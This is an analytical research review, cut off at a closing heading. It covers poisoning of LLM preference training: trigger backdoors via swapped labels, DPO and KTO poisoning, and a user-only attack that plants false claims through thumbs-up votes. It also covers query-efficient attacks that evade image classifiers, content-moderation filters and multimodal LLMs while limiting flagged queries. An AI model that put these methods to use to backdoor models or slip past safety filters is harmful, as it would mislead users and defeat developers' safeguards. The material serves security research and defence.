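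Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a classification model in which honest data varies randomly in every direction, including the trigger's. For a trigger of fixed strength, success depends on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, as the last column would suggest for very large datasets. They present their theory as an explanation of the near-constant counts, but in it the required share falls only if the trigger gets stronger. Their formula also makes an attack easiest along directions in which honest data varies least, although their commentary says the opposite. The formula fits the reconciliation, since honest data gives no information about a direction in which it doesn't vary.

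The experiments of Souly and colleagues fit this theory. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples by adding ordinary harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests that the model should refuse always equalled the number of poisoned ones, so the relevant honest data never outgrew the poison.

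They also tested training on examples that directly opposed the poisoned ones. They had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Tens of thousands of irrelevant examples had not done this, though the 100 relevant ones had the advantage of coming last in training.

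Another of their results doesn't fit this reconciliation. When the Llama model saw all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. In a log-linear model trained to its optimum, the order of the examples makes no difference and unrelated data doesn't affect the behaviour. The reconciliation is therefore a good account of poison mixed in with honest data, but it doesn't account for forgetting.

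If the theory is right, an attacker should need far fewer votes to teach a model a false claim about an obscure topic than one about a topic that many honest users ask about and rate.

### An answer must appear before anyone can upvote it

These counts assume that the attacker can get the wanted answer into the data. A voter can upvote only what the model writes. If an answer appears with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to see it once:

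| Chance that the answer appears | Attempts for one upvote | Attempts for 26 upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52 |

Side-by-side choices help the attacker a little. At p = 0.001, about one comparison in 500 pairs the wanted answer with a different one. Downvotes are less restricted, because the attacker can immediately downvote an answer that the model gives often, but this does not determine what replaces it.

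*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives this limit a formal basis for training algorithms that can explore a model's answers only by sampling them. To find a single rare answer that earns a high reward, such an algorithm must either keep sampling until the answer turns up or search the possible weights by brute force, which takes a number of queries exponential in the dimension of the weights. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for training on a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the starting model. The limit changes if the answers come from another source, so it does not apply to a dataset editor.

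A voter who also writes the prompts can get around the limit by raising p. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 cuts the work by a factor of 500, which no improvement in voting could match. Raising p further doesn't help. Hillel and colleagues aim for a probability near one half because an upvote teaches the model little if it would have given that answer anyway. In a simple mathematical model with two possible answers, the expected effect of one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

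The effect must then carry over from the attacker's prompt to the questions other people ask, so Hillel and colleagues want the prompt to resemble those questions. The 1/p rule does not quantify this second step.

### How far the results hold for neural networks

For neural networks, the log-linear theory is a guide to what makes an attack easier or harder, but its counts of false votes are not predictions. Yang and colleagues show that flipping a label still changes the gradient by an exact amount, β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. But that amount now depends on the current weights. An attacker can still look for flips that cancel the gradient at the target, but this only makes the target a flat point of the loss, and training may settle somewhere else. The lower bound is also weaker, because many settings of a network's weights produce the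 same behaviour and an attacker needs to reach only one of them.

The finding that some labels matter much more than others seems to carry over to neural reward models. *SAFER* (2025) reports experiments that flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train one. Flipping pairs chosen by internal features related to safety made the model much worse at judging safety, but it stayed about as good at judging ordinary chat. Flipping pairs chosen by their reward scores damaged both abilities.

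A model can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained models using DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to favour answers hostile to AI. The models came to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the text they wrote for new prompts. A calculation based on margins, like the 60% example, can therefore overstate the effect on what users see.

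The theory can also err in the other direction, by overestimating how many false votes an attack needs. Seddik and Seddik compared a linear classifier with one that could learn a single new feature, using images of handwritten digits. With 1% of the data poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the linear model and 97% of the time against the feature-learning model. In their theory, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the feature-learning one. A developer who treated a log-linear estimate of the votes needed as a safe minimum could badly underestimate the risk.

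Training settings that the theory ignores also affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

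## Experiments that steer models with false preferences

Until 2025, experiments on false preferences usually let the attacker edit the stored comparisons before training began. They showed that a small share of false preferences can change a finished model, but an ordinary user with only a feedback button could not have carried out most of the attacks. An experiment published in 2025 and revised in 2026 let the attacker submit only prompts and votes, and its full results are more mixed than its headline figures.

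### Attackers who could edit the data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest hired rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each one and votes for the more harmful of two answers, so that the finished model will obey any harmful request containing the trigger. They simulated this with about 42,500 existing comparisons, adding the trigger to some of the prompts and swapping the winning and losing answers to those prompts.

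Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) limited the attacker in *RLHFPoison* to swapping labels. The aim was to make a chat model write longer answers, which cost more because providers usually charge by length. The attacker could see the whole dataset and had a reward model trained on honest labels. The attacker took the pairs in which the losing answer was longer, dropped those where a swap would noticeably damage the model's safety, and swapped the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest differences in length.

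In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could add whole comparisons, including the text of the answers, to make a model mention a chosen company or group in a good or bad light. A language model wrote the planted answers, which closely resembled honest ones. The developer then trained the chat model in rounds. In each round, the chat model generated 32 answers to every prompt, and the developer trained it on the answer that the reward model scored highest. In most of the experiments, one round was enough to double the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted, and further rounds usually raised it again.

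*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) attacked 21 models and found that larger ones were not reliably more resistant. The attacks' effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the share of data poisoned. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs. Attacks on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, had needed at least 4%.

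| Study | What the attacker could do | Share poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Add a trigger and swap labels | 0.5% | With the trigger, the safer answer scored higher in 42.5% of tests, down from 73% |
| Rando and Tramèr, chat model | Add a trigger and swap labels | About 5% | The model obeyed harmful requests that contained the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | Swap selected labels | 5% | Answers were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
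| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add whole comparisons | 1% to 4.6% | The reward model preferred planted answers to honest winners in 88% to 90% of tests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Add a trigger and swap labels in selected pairs | 0.5% | DPO produced a working backdoor |

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 1% of the larger dataset, but a reward model trained on the clean data already preferred the planted answers 65% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written them well. Their result on the smaller dataset is stronger evidence, because poisoning 4.6% of the data raised the rate from 22% to 88%.

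Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to change the chat model as to change the reward model. A reward model scores any text it receives, but reinforcement learning can reinforce a harmful answer only after the chat model has written one, and the attacker can't control what it writes at that stage. The 5% figure for the chat model also assumes that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts for reinforcement learning, so that the trigger appears in the chat model's training. An attack limited to one topic, murder, worked with 3% poisoned data but had little effect on other topics.

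### Does the number or the share of false examples matter?

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the amount of training data grew. This challenged the idea that a developer with more honest data is safer, an impression that studies can give when they report only the poisoned share. Using 250 documents, only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, they planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents.

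The evidence from preference data is less clear. Rando and Tramèr trained the chat model for two passes with 3% of the pairs poisoned. This exposed it to poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 times in one pass with 5% poisoned, yet the backdoor was weaker. They concluded that the share of poisoned pairs mattered more than the number. But the second pass also doubled the model's exposure to unpoisoned pairs, and it repeated old poisoned pairs instead of adding new ones. The unpoisoned pairs in this dataset also favoured safer answers, so they worked directly against the attack. This is the case in which theory predicts that the share should matter.

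### Poison at more than one stage

Developers usually train a chat model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of poisoning both stages. In the fine-tuning data, the attacker replaced some example refusals with harmful answers and added a trigger phrase to the requests. In the preference data, the attacker added the same phrase to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

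With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and DPO as the second stage, the attack had these success rates:

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean DPO training seemed to remove the first-stage backdoor, but a small amount of poisoned DPO data brought it back. Sanderson and colleagues therefore argue that testing one stage at a time underestimates the danger.

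They describe the second and fourth rows as two ways of using the same 1.5% budget. But the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the split attack needs fewer poisoned examples than this comparison implies. There were 4,500 refusal examples and, if they used the same full set of comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, about 42,500 pairs. In that case, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples, compared with about 640 for DPO alone.

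With PPO as the second stage, the attack didn't work when only one stage was poisoned. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning the supervised stage as well worked on the larger models but failed on the smallest. This is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr, who also put their poisoned data into the supervised stage but reported that the attack worked without it. The two teams used different models and settings, so each result could be right for its own setup. If the newer result holds more widely, false votes would have little effect on a model trained with PPO unless someone had also tampered with an earlier stage, which a user can't do.

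### How the user-only attack works

In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can only type prompts and click feedback buttons, like any chatbot user. The attacker writes a prompt with two answers to a question, one ordinary and one false, and asks the model to pick one at random. If the model returns the false answer, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. If it returns the ordinary one, the attacker gives it a thumbs-down. Each stored record then contains a real user's vote on an answer written by the developer's own model.

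The attacker wants the model to be equally likely to give the false answer or the ordinary one. The theory predicts that the expected shift in the model from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the false answer. This shift is largest at p = 0.5, and falls to 19% of the maximum at p = 0.05 and 4% at p = 0.99. Downvoting the ordinary answer follows the same formula as upvoting the false one, so at p = 0.5 the attacker can cast a useful vote whichever answer the model gives.

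Real models come close enough to an even split. A conference poster by Hilel and colleagues reports how often three models gave the false answer when they received an attack prompt:

| Model | Chance of the false answer | Push per attempt, as a share of the maximum | Attempts to collect 200 false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68% | 87% | 294 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47% | over 99% | 429 |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 98% | 465 |

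The last two columns are calculated from the first, assuming that all the remaining answers were the ordinary alternative, though some may have been refusals or something else.

Training on a vote changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts, so the model can become more likely to give the false answer when other people ask ordinary questions. To encourage this, Hilel and colleagues also tested a version of the prompt that ends with the ordinary question.

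### What the training records contained

The main experiment used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 33, or about 60 updates, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A run took less than an hour on a single high-end processor.

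According to the paper's appendix, a script created the poisoned records without live conversations with Zephyr. It combined prompts with answers from prepared files and attached fixed labels. A language model had written the false claims, and the script entered them as if Zephyr had just chosen them. The ordinary alternatives came from Zephyr.

This shortcut probably makes little difference for short factual claims. The attack prompt already contains both answers, so the model only has to repeat one, and the measured rates show that it often chooses the false one. But a script avoids problems a real user would face, such as refusals, reworded answers and answers that mix the two claims. The experiment therefore shows how training on a successful set of votes affects the model, but not that a user could collect those votes from a working product.

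### Strong results when the model chooses, weak ones when it writes

Hilel and colleagues tested three kinds of attack: false facts about invented creatures, false financial news such as a stock market crash, and code that skips checking a website's security certificate. They measured success with multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

| Attacker's aim | Test | Before training | After training |
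|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones | Multiple choice | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 3% or less | 60% |
| Invented fact, 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 | Open-ended | Not reported here | 16% |

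The 65% result came from the prompt that ended with the ordinary question. The appendix describes multiple-choice questions with two options, one false and one ordinary, so a model that picks the false answer 51% of the time is close to chance. The training had removed Zephyr's strong preference for the ordinary answer but had not created a firm preference for the false one. The false-news result is clearer evidence of a planted preference, although the headlines were plausible enough that the untrained model already picked them a third of the time.

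The diluted test is the best evidence that a small number of false votes can steer a model. Poisoned examples made up about 1% of the data, yet the model picked the false headline 73% of the time. The clean feedback presumably didn't cover these headlines, so it would not have counteracted the attack. Hilel and colleagues conclude from this and similar tests that the effect depends on the number of false votes, not their share of the data. Their evidence covers one model and datasets of about 10,000 examples, a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues tested.

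On open-ended questions, only 16% of answers showed the invented facts, even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The team's poster lists open-ended rates of 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news at large volumes of training data, compared with 86.7% for false news on multiple-choice questions.

Even the 16% may overstate how often the model repeated the planted claim. GPT-4o graded the answers, basing 70% of the score on whether the answer repeated a false claim and 30% on subtler signs of influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4 out of 1, so one that only partly repeated the claim could count.

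One likely reason for the gap is that the multiple-choice test closely resembles the attack. In both, the false claim is already in the prompt and the model only has to pick it, whereas an open-ended question requires the model to produce the claim from memory. The votes may have taught Zephyr to favour the claim when it appears in the prompt, without teaching it to recall the claim unaided. Such a preference could still do harm if the model later processed a web page containing the same claim and had to judge whether to repeat it, but the experiments did not test this.

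The result for insecure code fits this explanation. The insecure version differs from the safe one by a single setting that programmers sometimes use and that the model already knew, so training only had to make the model use it more often. The attack also used a lot of poisoned data, at least in the first version of the paper, where 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned and the success rate was 53%. Hilel and colleagues say that a few hundred examples can shift the model's behaviour, but their headline result for code doesn't show what a few hundred would achieve.

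### Mixed results with DPO

The user-only attack was much weaker when Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, possibly because DPO can widen the gap in probability between two answers without making the preferred one likely. They report success rates of 11% and 5%. Their abstract says that the effects persist under both methods, but these figures support that claim only weakly.

DPO does not reliably protect a model, however. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% success by poisoning 2% of DPO pairs at random. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacked models that handle both images and text, with the aim of making them give misleading answers about how healthy junk food is. The attacker selected the false preferences that would shift the model most:

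| Model | Success with 2% poisoned | Success with 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.5% | 73.5% |

Performance on clean inputs stayed above 95% in every case, so an ordinary test of quality would probably have missed the attack.

The attackers in these successful experiments could attach a trigger to any stored prompt or search for the most effective pairs, which a user can't do. Sanderson and colleagues also wanted a behaviour that the model was capable of, since a model that refuses a harmful request can often still write the answer. At most, the evidence shows that success under DPO varies widely with the behaviour, the model and the choice of pairs.

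### Votes without prompts, and prompts without votes

No published experiment appears to test an attacker who only votes on the answers a product shows, without writing the prompts or choosing which comparisons to judge. The user-only attack does not fill this gap because the attacker writes the prompt that introduces the false claim, such as an invented creature or a fake headline. An attacker who could only vote would have no way to introduce such a claim.

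Label-flipping attacks, such as those studied by Yang and colleagues and in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), are closer to what a voter could do, but an attacker who can search a whole dataset for labels to flip has more power than a voter.

Wang and colleagues ran the nearest practical test as a comparison to show the value of their selection method. They randomly chose pairs in which the longer answer had lost and swapped their labels, up to 5% of the dataset. This resembles having some voters always choose the longer answer. If the longer answer loses about half the time, such voters would have to cast about 10% of all votes to change 5% of the labels.

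| Training labels | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| 5% swapped at random among suitable pairs | 74 tokens | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% swapped after careful selection | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |

Random swaps made answers about 17% longer, while carefully selected ones made them about 36% longer. The random swaps also harmed safety more, because some taught the reward model to prefer a harmful answer that happened to be longer. Real voters could have the same problem, since they cannot choose pairs whose answers differ only in length. The harm to safety might also alert the developer.

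This result suggests that votes alone can strengthen a trait that varies naturally between answers, such as length. It comes from a single experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model, in which the simulated voters controlled a large share of the data. Votes might also strengthen flattery or a preference for one brand, but only if the model's ordinary answers already vary in that trait.

Attackers can also do harm with prompts alone. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, tested attacks by users whose prompts enter the training data but who don't control the rewards. Some of the prompts drew out toxic answers that the developer's own reward model mistakenly scored highly. With 1% of the prompts poisoned, a trigger word raised the trained model's toxicity score to as much as twice its normal level. A developer who discards all public votes but keeps the prompts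 is therefore still open to some kinds of poisoning.

### How far the results apply to commercial systems

No one is known to have independently replicated the user-only attack, and no one has publicly tested it on a commercial system from the first vote to the next release. The original tests covered two invented facts, four false headlines and one kind of insecure code. With so few targets, an unusually easy or difficult one could change the averages considerably.

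The greater size of commercial models is not a good reason to dismiss the attack. Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold for models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and *PoisonBench* found no dependable benefit from size. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments, only the smallest model resisted. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, so the attack's first step works on at least one commercial model. Only the developer could test whether votes on those answers would change the next model.

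How a product uses votes probably matters more than the size of its model. Hilel and colleagues trained directly on individual marks, so each poisoned answer became a training example. At Meta, a thumbs-up instead trains a classifier that helps rank answers to other people's prompts. To spread a false claim about an obscure topic, an attacker would have to raise the classifier's score for that claim, and the chat model would then have to write the claim without the attacker's help. OpenAI used thumbs data as one reward among several, which would weaken a false vote unless the other rewards happened to favour the same answer. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a model trained only on rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, has no preference labels for an attacker to poison.

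The number of votes needed on a large product is very uncertain. The diluted experiment worked with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. If success depends on the number of poisoned votes, about 100 could also be enough among a million honest ones, and one determined person could cast those 100 votes. If it depends on their share, the attacker would need about 10,000 votes and probably many fake accounts. The existing experiments on preference data are too small to settle this. Developers also choose which feedback to keep, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed filters may already remove the kind of records they used.

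The risk is clearest for developers who fine-tune a model directly and often on a modest amount of unfiltered public feedback. A company that fine-tunes an open 7-billion-parameter model on its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would come close to the tested conditions. Even then, the evidence suggests that an attacker could more easily make an existing bad behavior more common than teach the model a new falsehood that it repeats unprompted.

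## Experiments that find a model's decision boundary from its choices

An attacker can learn from a trained model's choices without interfering in its training. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's top label. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a nearly identical one that gets a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker only needs to know whether each test image still gets the original label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

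### Following the boundary back to the original image

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image the model already mislabels, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original picture. Starting from the original would usually return the same label, because small random changes rarely alter it. Each step of the attack shifts the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly closer. The attack keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the size of the random shifts so that about half of them leave the label wrong.

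On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the final images were about as close to the originals as those from attacks with full access to the model. Producing each one took about 1.2 million queries, though far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see. The closest images would also be difficult to use in practice, because their colour values typically differed from the original by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, so saving the image would round most of the change away.

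The Boundary Attack wastes information because it learns nothing from a rejected step except that the step failed. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, uses every answer. It repeats three steps:

1. A binary search between the current wrongly labelled image and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The attack makes many small random changes to that point and checks which ones keep the wrong label. As with comparisons, a signed average of the changes gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary.
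3. The attack moves the image in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then returns to the binary search.

The attack uses 100 random changes in the first round and more in later rounds, because it needs a better estimate to make progress near the original. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 categories. The table shows their median distances converted to the typical change in a colour value, on the 0–255 scale.

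| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 54.5 | 25.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 7.2 |

HopSkipJump got slightly closer to the original with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Forcing a chosen label was much harder for both attacks.

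Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial services from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. The attack used only the top name from each reply. It worked on several images, but most needed typical changes of about 8 to 25 steps, far more than were needed for the laboratory classifiers.

### Recent attacks need far fewer queries

The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries and on 92% within 500. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the attack could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 steps on a 0–255 scale.

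DPAttack builds on two earlier attacks that raise or lower every colour value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find the right pattern of increases and decreases. RayS, the older of the two, flips blocks of the pattern and uses binary search to measure how large a change each promising pattern needs to produce a wrong label. ADBA uses fewer queries by comparing two patterns directly. It shrinks both changes together until only one still produces a wrong label, and keeps that pattern. The attacker thus uses the classifier as a comparison oracle, and each comparison takes a few queries.

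DPAttack adds a better starting pattern, which it builds from the original image's mixture of coarse and fine detail without using any queries. It then flips patches that follow the shapes in this pattern instead of cutting across them. Liu and colleagues tested all three attacks on 200 images:

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
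| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99% | 100% |

The advantage over ADBA is large at 50 queries and small by 1,000. Liu and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump and reported a 21% success rate within 5,000 queries. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which half the ImageNet images needed a maximum change of about 4 steps by that point. The two teams may have used different settings, and the 21% figure is probably not a fair measure of progress since 2019.

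A hundred yes-or-no answers are far too few to measure a direction accurately across the roughly 150,000 colour values of an ImageNet picture, but the attacks can succeed without an accurate direction. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of the slopes was enough to fool a classifier more than 70% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. Successful attacks averaged about 10 to 20 queries, compared with tens or hundreds for ADBA. These averages exclude images on which an attack failed.

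Targeted attacks are still much harder. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, gave their attack one example image from the target category and up to 5,000 queries:

| Dataset | Categories | Largest change allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 steps | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 steps | 30% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 steps | 40% |

The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks because a change of 51 steps is a fifth of the full colour range. The main difficulty was finding any pattern that led to the chosen label. Even with 10,000 queries and no limit on the size of the change, the search found one for only 42% of the ImageNet pictures. With 30 examples of the target category, the success rate rose from 40% to 77%. On CIFAR-10, training models to withstand altered images cut the success rate from 81% to about 6%.

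### When a flagged query costs more than the rest

All these results count every query equally. Suppose instead that an attacker wants to get a banned picture past a social network's content filter. Each time the filter recognises a test image as banned, the network may record a violation, and after several violations it may suspend the account. Images that pass the filter cost the attacker almost nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed a different measure:

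Cost = c₀ × total queries + c₁ × flagged queries

Here c₀ is the small cost of every query, and c₁ is the extra cost of a query that the filter flags. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that c₁ is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀.

Existing attacks do badly on this measure. In tests on ImageNet, with the original label standing in for banned content, the filter would have flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. HopSkipJump is flagged often because both of its main parts, a binary search and small random changes around a point on the boundary, land on the forbidden side about half the time.

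The attacker can reduce flagged queries by approaching the boundary from the permitted side. If the line between a permitted image and the banned original has 10,000 possible stopping points, a binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, about 7 of them flagged. Moving one point at a time from the permitted end produces one flagged query but may take up to 10,000 queries. Moving 100 points at a time until a query is flagged, then going back to search the last stretch point by point, takes two flagged queries and at most about 200 in total. The paper's title refers to a well-known puzzle with the same trade-off, in which the solver must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

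This approach works for measuring the distance to the boundary along a known line, but not for testing random changes around a boundary point, because the attacker can't know in advance which ones the filter will flag. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replaced those random checks in HopSkipJump with distance measurements like those in OPT, an older and less efficient attack. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed distance from the original. The figures for the modified attacks are calculated from the reported reductions.

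| Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, one-stage search | 103 | 290 |
| RayS, two-stage search | 138 | 77 |
| OPT, original | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT, one-stage search | 686 | 1.7 million |
| OPT, two-stage search | 1,216 | 22,000 |
| HopSkipJump, original | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump, one-stage search | 611 | 1.1 million |

The modified versions of RayS also stop a search early once it has found a clear improvement. With the two-stage search, RayS needs fewer flagged queries and fewer ordinary ones, so the change is worthwhile whatever a flagged query costs. For HopSkipJump, avoiding about 340 flagged queries takes over a million extra ordinary queries. This is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one, which is within the estimated range but not certain.

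Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that leaving unflagged queries out of the count is also unrealistic. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, one account would need more than 15 months to post 1.1 million test images. Their attacks search closer to the permitted side when a flagged query counts more heavily relative to an unflagged one. The attacks also centre their random checks on a point slightly inside the permitted region, so that fewer are flagged, and give extra weight to those that are.

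In one test, each flagged query counted as 1,000 ordinary ones, and the budget was enough for about 500 standard HopSkipJump queries. The adapted attack got about twice as close to the original image as standard HopSkipJump. When each flagged query counted as two ordinary ones, the adapted attack got about 5% closer than the standard one. Salmani and colleagues' versions also needed fewer flagged queries than the modified HopSkipJump of 2023, so the 2023 attack's figures are no longer the best available.

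Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 images. The original attack typically needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified attack needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. If an attacker abandoned each account after seven violations, the point at which Facebook imposes a one-day restriction, the modified attack would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are estimates, because the detector was a paid service that did not penalise flagged queries. The changes to the images were large enough to see.

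### Asking a model which of two images is closer

If a language model accepts images, an attacker can show it two versions of a picture and ask which is closer to the attacker's goal. An attacker can't do this with an image classifier, which only labels one picture at a time. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that repeatedly alters a small part of the picture and keeps the change if the model judges the new version closer to the goal.

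The test used 57 ImageNet photographs that every model recognised before the attack. The program could make up to 1,000 queries per image and change each colour value by up to 32 steps. An attack succeeded if the model answered that the picture did not show the original object. Zhang and colleagues also tried transferred examples, which are pictures altered to fool other, publicly available models. They used these both alone and as starting points for the comparisons.

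| Model | Comparisons alone | Transferred example alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
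| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

For some models, the combined results depend heavily on the transferred examples. On GPT-5 mini, those examples worked on 41 of the 57 pictures, and the comparisons raised the total to 46. The comparisons added much more on Claude Opus 4, raising the total from 18 to 37. With only 57 pictures, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

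Asking a model for a numerical confidence did not work. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, almost always answered 0, 5 or 95, so a small improvement in the attack left the number unchanged. Zhang and colleagues could also see this model's internal probabilities, so they could check its comparisons. It wrongly preferred a new version of the attack only when the old and new versions were nearly equal. More often it missed an improvement, which slowed the attack but did not send it in the wrong direction.

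Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack this way. Success rose steeply with size among the Qwen models, but the two Llama models differed by only one picture, and the smallest of the three Claude models was the easiest to fool. The Qwen result is more likely to come from the larger model giving more useful comparisons than from it recognising images less reliably. The smallest Qwen model often couldn't tell the two versions of a picture apart and kept choosing the one shown first, even after Zhang and colleagues swapped them. When the attack could use internal probabilities instead of comparisons, it succeeded on 93% of pictures for the smallest Qwen model and 82.5% for the largest.

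Using internal probabilities usually worked much better than using comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, it raised the success rate from 50.8% to 87.7%. Theory suggests that choices can be almost as useful as noisy scores, but it assumes that both depend on the same hidden quantity. A language model's choice of which of two pictures looks less like a fish may not match its answer to a question about one picture alone.

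Zhang and colleagues also found that comparison answers were informative in tests of text safeguards.

### Refusals, comparisons and votes

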